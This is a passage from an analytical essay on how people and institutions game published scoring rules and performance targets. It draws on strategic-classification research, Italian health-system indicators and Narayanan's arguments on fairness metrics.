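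Secrecy seriously disadvantages the people being judged. Neither Eric Loomis nor the judges who heard his appeal could find out how COMPAS weighted his answers. Secrecy also did little to prevent gaming in his case, because defendants cannot change their age or past convictions to get a better score. The argument for secrecy is stronger where people can easily change the inputs, as insurers can by adding diagnoses. Yet Medicare publishes its payment formula, which shows insurers which diagnoses raise their payments but also lets outsiders calculate how much the government overpays.

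### When applicants respond to a published rule

Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo and colleagues set out the standard model of people adapting to a published rule in *Strategic Classification* (2016). An institution announces its rule, and each applicant then changes the features the rule uses if being accepted is worth more to them than the effort or money the change takes. The institution should therefore choose the rule that will be most accurate after people have responded, which may differ from the one that best fits past data.

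Suppose a hospital scores applicants for nursing training, and those with a true score of 60 or more will do well. Being accepted is worth 20 units to each applicant. Coaching in interview tricks raises an applicant's score without making them a better nurse. The burden of each added point is one unit for most applicants and two for those with less money or free time.

| Applicant | Published bar of 60 | Published bar of 80 |
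|---|---|---|
| True score 50 | Pays 10, accepted | Would have to pay 30, rejected |
| True score 65 | Accepted at no cost | Pays 15, accepted |
| True score 65, double costs | Accepted at no cost | Would have to pay 30, rejected |
| True score 85 | Accepted at no cost | Accepted at no cost |

If the hospital sets the bar at 60, it accepts unqualified people who have paid for coaching. A bar of 80 keeps them out, but some good applicants then have to buy useless coaching, and others cannot afford it. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019), Smitha Milli and colleagues proved more generally that guarding a rule against gaming increases the burden on qualified people, and that this burden can fall more heavily on a disadvantaged group.

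Keeping the rule secret would not necessarily help. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme et al., 2021) studies applicants who have to guess the rule from other people's results. The institution can no longer predict how these applicants will respond, so its decisions may be less accurate than under an open rule.

### Making real improvement the best strategy

Coaching in the nursing example achieves nothing, but some ways of raising a score are worthwhile. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, 2019) examines when a rule can encourage them. In its model, people divide a fixed amount of effort among several activities. The institution sees only the measures those activities affect, and it can use any rule that never penalises a better result. Such a rule can make a useful activity the best choice if and only if no mix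 of other activities would do at least as well on every measure with less effort.

In this invented example, a hospital manager has an hour to spend, and the ministry sees the recorded waiting times and a patient survey. The first two columns show the gain in points.

| Use of one hour | Recorded waits | Patient survey | Total, equal weights | Total after an audit, recorded waits counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
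| Organise the department better | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Alter departure times | 8 (4 after the audit) | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Survey only satisfied patients | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Before the audit, the manager can get the same scores by spending 22.5 minutes on each of the two tricks, 45 minutes in all, as by spending an hour on better organisation. Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition therefore fails, and no choice of weights will make honest work the manager's best option.

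Suppose auditors catch enough false departure times to halve the gain from altering them. Matching an hour of honest work with the two tricks then takes over 67 minutes, so a suitable rule exists. Counting recorded waits twice, for example, gives 9 points an hour for better organisation and 8 for either trick. Neither the audit nor the second measure would have been enough alone. If the ministry had looked only at recorded waits, altering them would still have earned 4 points an hour after the audit, compared with 3 for better organisation.

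The ministry could calculate those weights only because it knew how much each trick gains. Real managers know more about this than their ministry does, and they may invent new tricks. The condition is therefore more useful for thinking about a target than as a formula for setting one. A ministry can use it to look for the easiest way of meeting the target and ask whether an audit or a second measure could make that way harder.

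### More measures, new measures and smaller rewards

The model leaves out the drawbacks of adding measures. Rotondo, Giovanelli and colleagues (2026), in *The Consequences of Performance Measurement Systems in Multilevel Governance Health Systems*, studied Italy, where the national government monitors regions on 88 indicators and ties a small financial reward to 22 of them. A separate national programme compares hospitals on about 200 more, and each region adds its own. One director counted 600 indicators for a single organisation. Another had instructions to increase activity, cut waiting lists and reduce drug prescriptions, and thought these goals were impossible to reconcile. A head physician received ten objectives for the coming year, none of which concerned services to patients.

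The interviews cannot show how common such problems are. Managers also said that comparisons with other organisations helped them find better methods, and that figures made it harder for a department head to win extra staff simply by threatening to stop services.

A second measure offers protection only if people care about it. Regional officials told Rotondo and colleagues that both national systems mattered in principle, but regions under financial recovery plans gave priority to the one linked to money and to their own autonomy. In these regions' evaluations of their hospitals, the 22 rewarded indicators made up 23 per cent of the total weight on average, compared with 16 per cent across all regions.

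Changing the measures gives people less time to perfect ways of gaming them. Italian managers complained that goals that stay the same year after year make organisations rigid. Medicare's new payment formula shows that a well-chosen revision can remove much of the inflation in a measure. But revision breaks comparisons over time, as when Texas began asking drivers their race. It can also leave gaps, and the proposed organ rule would still count research pancreases towards the donation rate. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, who criticised England's star ratings, suggested making the details of each assessment less predictable instead. This resembles the random checks in Gujarat, but a hospital may reasonably object to learning only afterwards what counted.

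Smaller rewards reduce the motive to game, and in the multitask model they are better when a rewarded task competes with an unmeasured one. However, they also reduce the motive to improve. Reported waits generally did not improve in the UK countries without England's penalties. Mild pressure also doesn't prevent gaming. In New Zealand it still led to gaming, which intensified after the early improvements. A government might therefore do best to set a strong target while there are easy improvements to make and then weaken it, though nobody seems to have tested this.

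Removing the cut-off is a more modest change. A hospital paid for reducing its average wait has no special reason to move a patient at three hours and 59 minutes. It can still falsify times, but taking a few minutes off one patient's recorded wait no longer earns it as much.

### Diagnosis without a binding number

Narayanan argues that measures of fairness should have no required value, which is the weakest possible incentive. He also defended this position in a 2023 textbook with Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt. He would treat a gap between groups as a reason to investigate the whole system of decisions, including the people who use the software.

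Hiring software is his clearest example. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has allowed an independent test of whether its product identifies good employees. Journalists found that digitally adding a bookshelf to the background made one video-interview tool give the same applicant a much higher score. In a large enough sample, a tool that scored people at random would have impact ratios close to 1, so it would do very well in an audit under Local Law 144.

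Narayanan thinks fairness metrics can't address the causes of many of the worst harms. In the Netherlands, officials used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, often on flawed data and with no chance to appeal. The resulting scandal brought down the government in 2021. Appeals could have corrected individual errors even if the system had made them equally often in every group. Other problems require reforming the institution itself. He cites a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people whether they would rather be the victim of a particular crime or spend a specified time in jail. The answers implied that even short detention is a grave harm, and that no existing risk score can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify it. On that view, courts should detain far fewer people, whichever fairness metric their risk scores satisfy.

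One objection is that institutions may do nothing unless they must meet a numerical target. Appeals need paid staff, which removes much of the reason to automate, and a promise to reform has no deadline. Narayanan's examples partly support this objection. Amazon abandoned a CV-screening tool that was biased against women, and a British police force changed a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. He acknowledges that campaigners have found it much harder to win appeals and similar protections than to get statistical gaps fixed, and that even those fixes took public scrutiny or the threat of legal action.

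Local Law 144 comes close to the policy he recommends, since it requires employers to publish a diagnosis without setting a pass mark. Few employers have published anything. A pass mark would not have solved that problem, because employers could still have decided that the law did not cover them, and those with poor results would have had even more reason to do so.

It seems better to require an institution to act on a bad result than to require it to reach a set figure. If a hospital's model misses more ill patients in one group, for example, the hospital could have to investigate the cause, publish its findings and offer patients in that group a second test. The hospital would still have some incentive to aim for the figure itself. The four-fifths rule is officially only a reason to look more closely, yet Wright and colleagues note that employers and developers have strong incentives to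 aim for it. But the incentive is weaker when falling short leads to an investigation rather than a fine. A hospital could still respond with a bland report that changes nothing, so an outside regulator needs the power to reject the report and to check whether patients in that group are getting better care.
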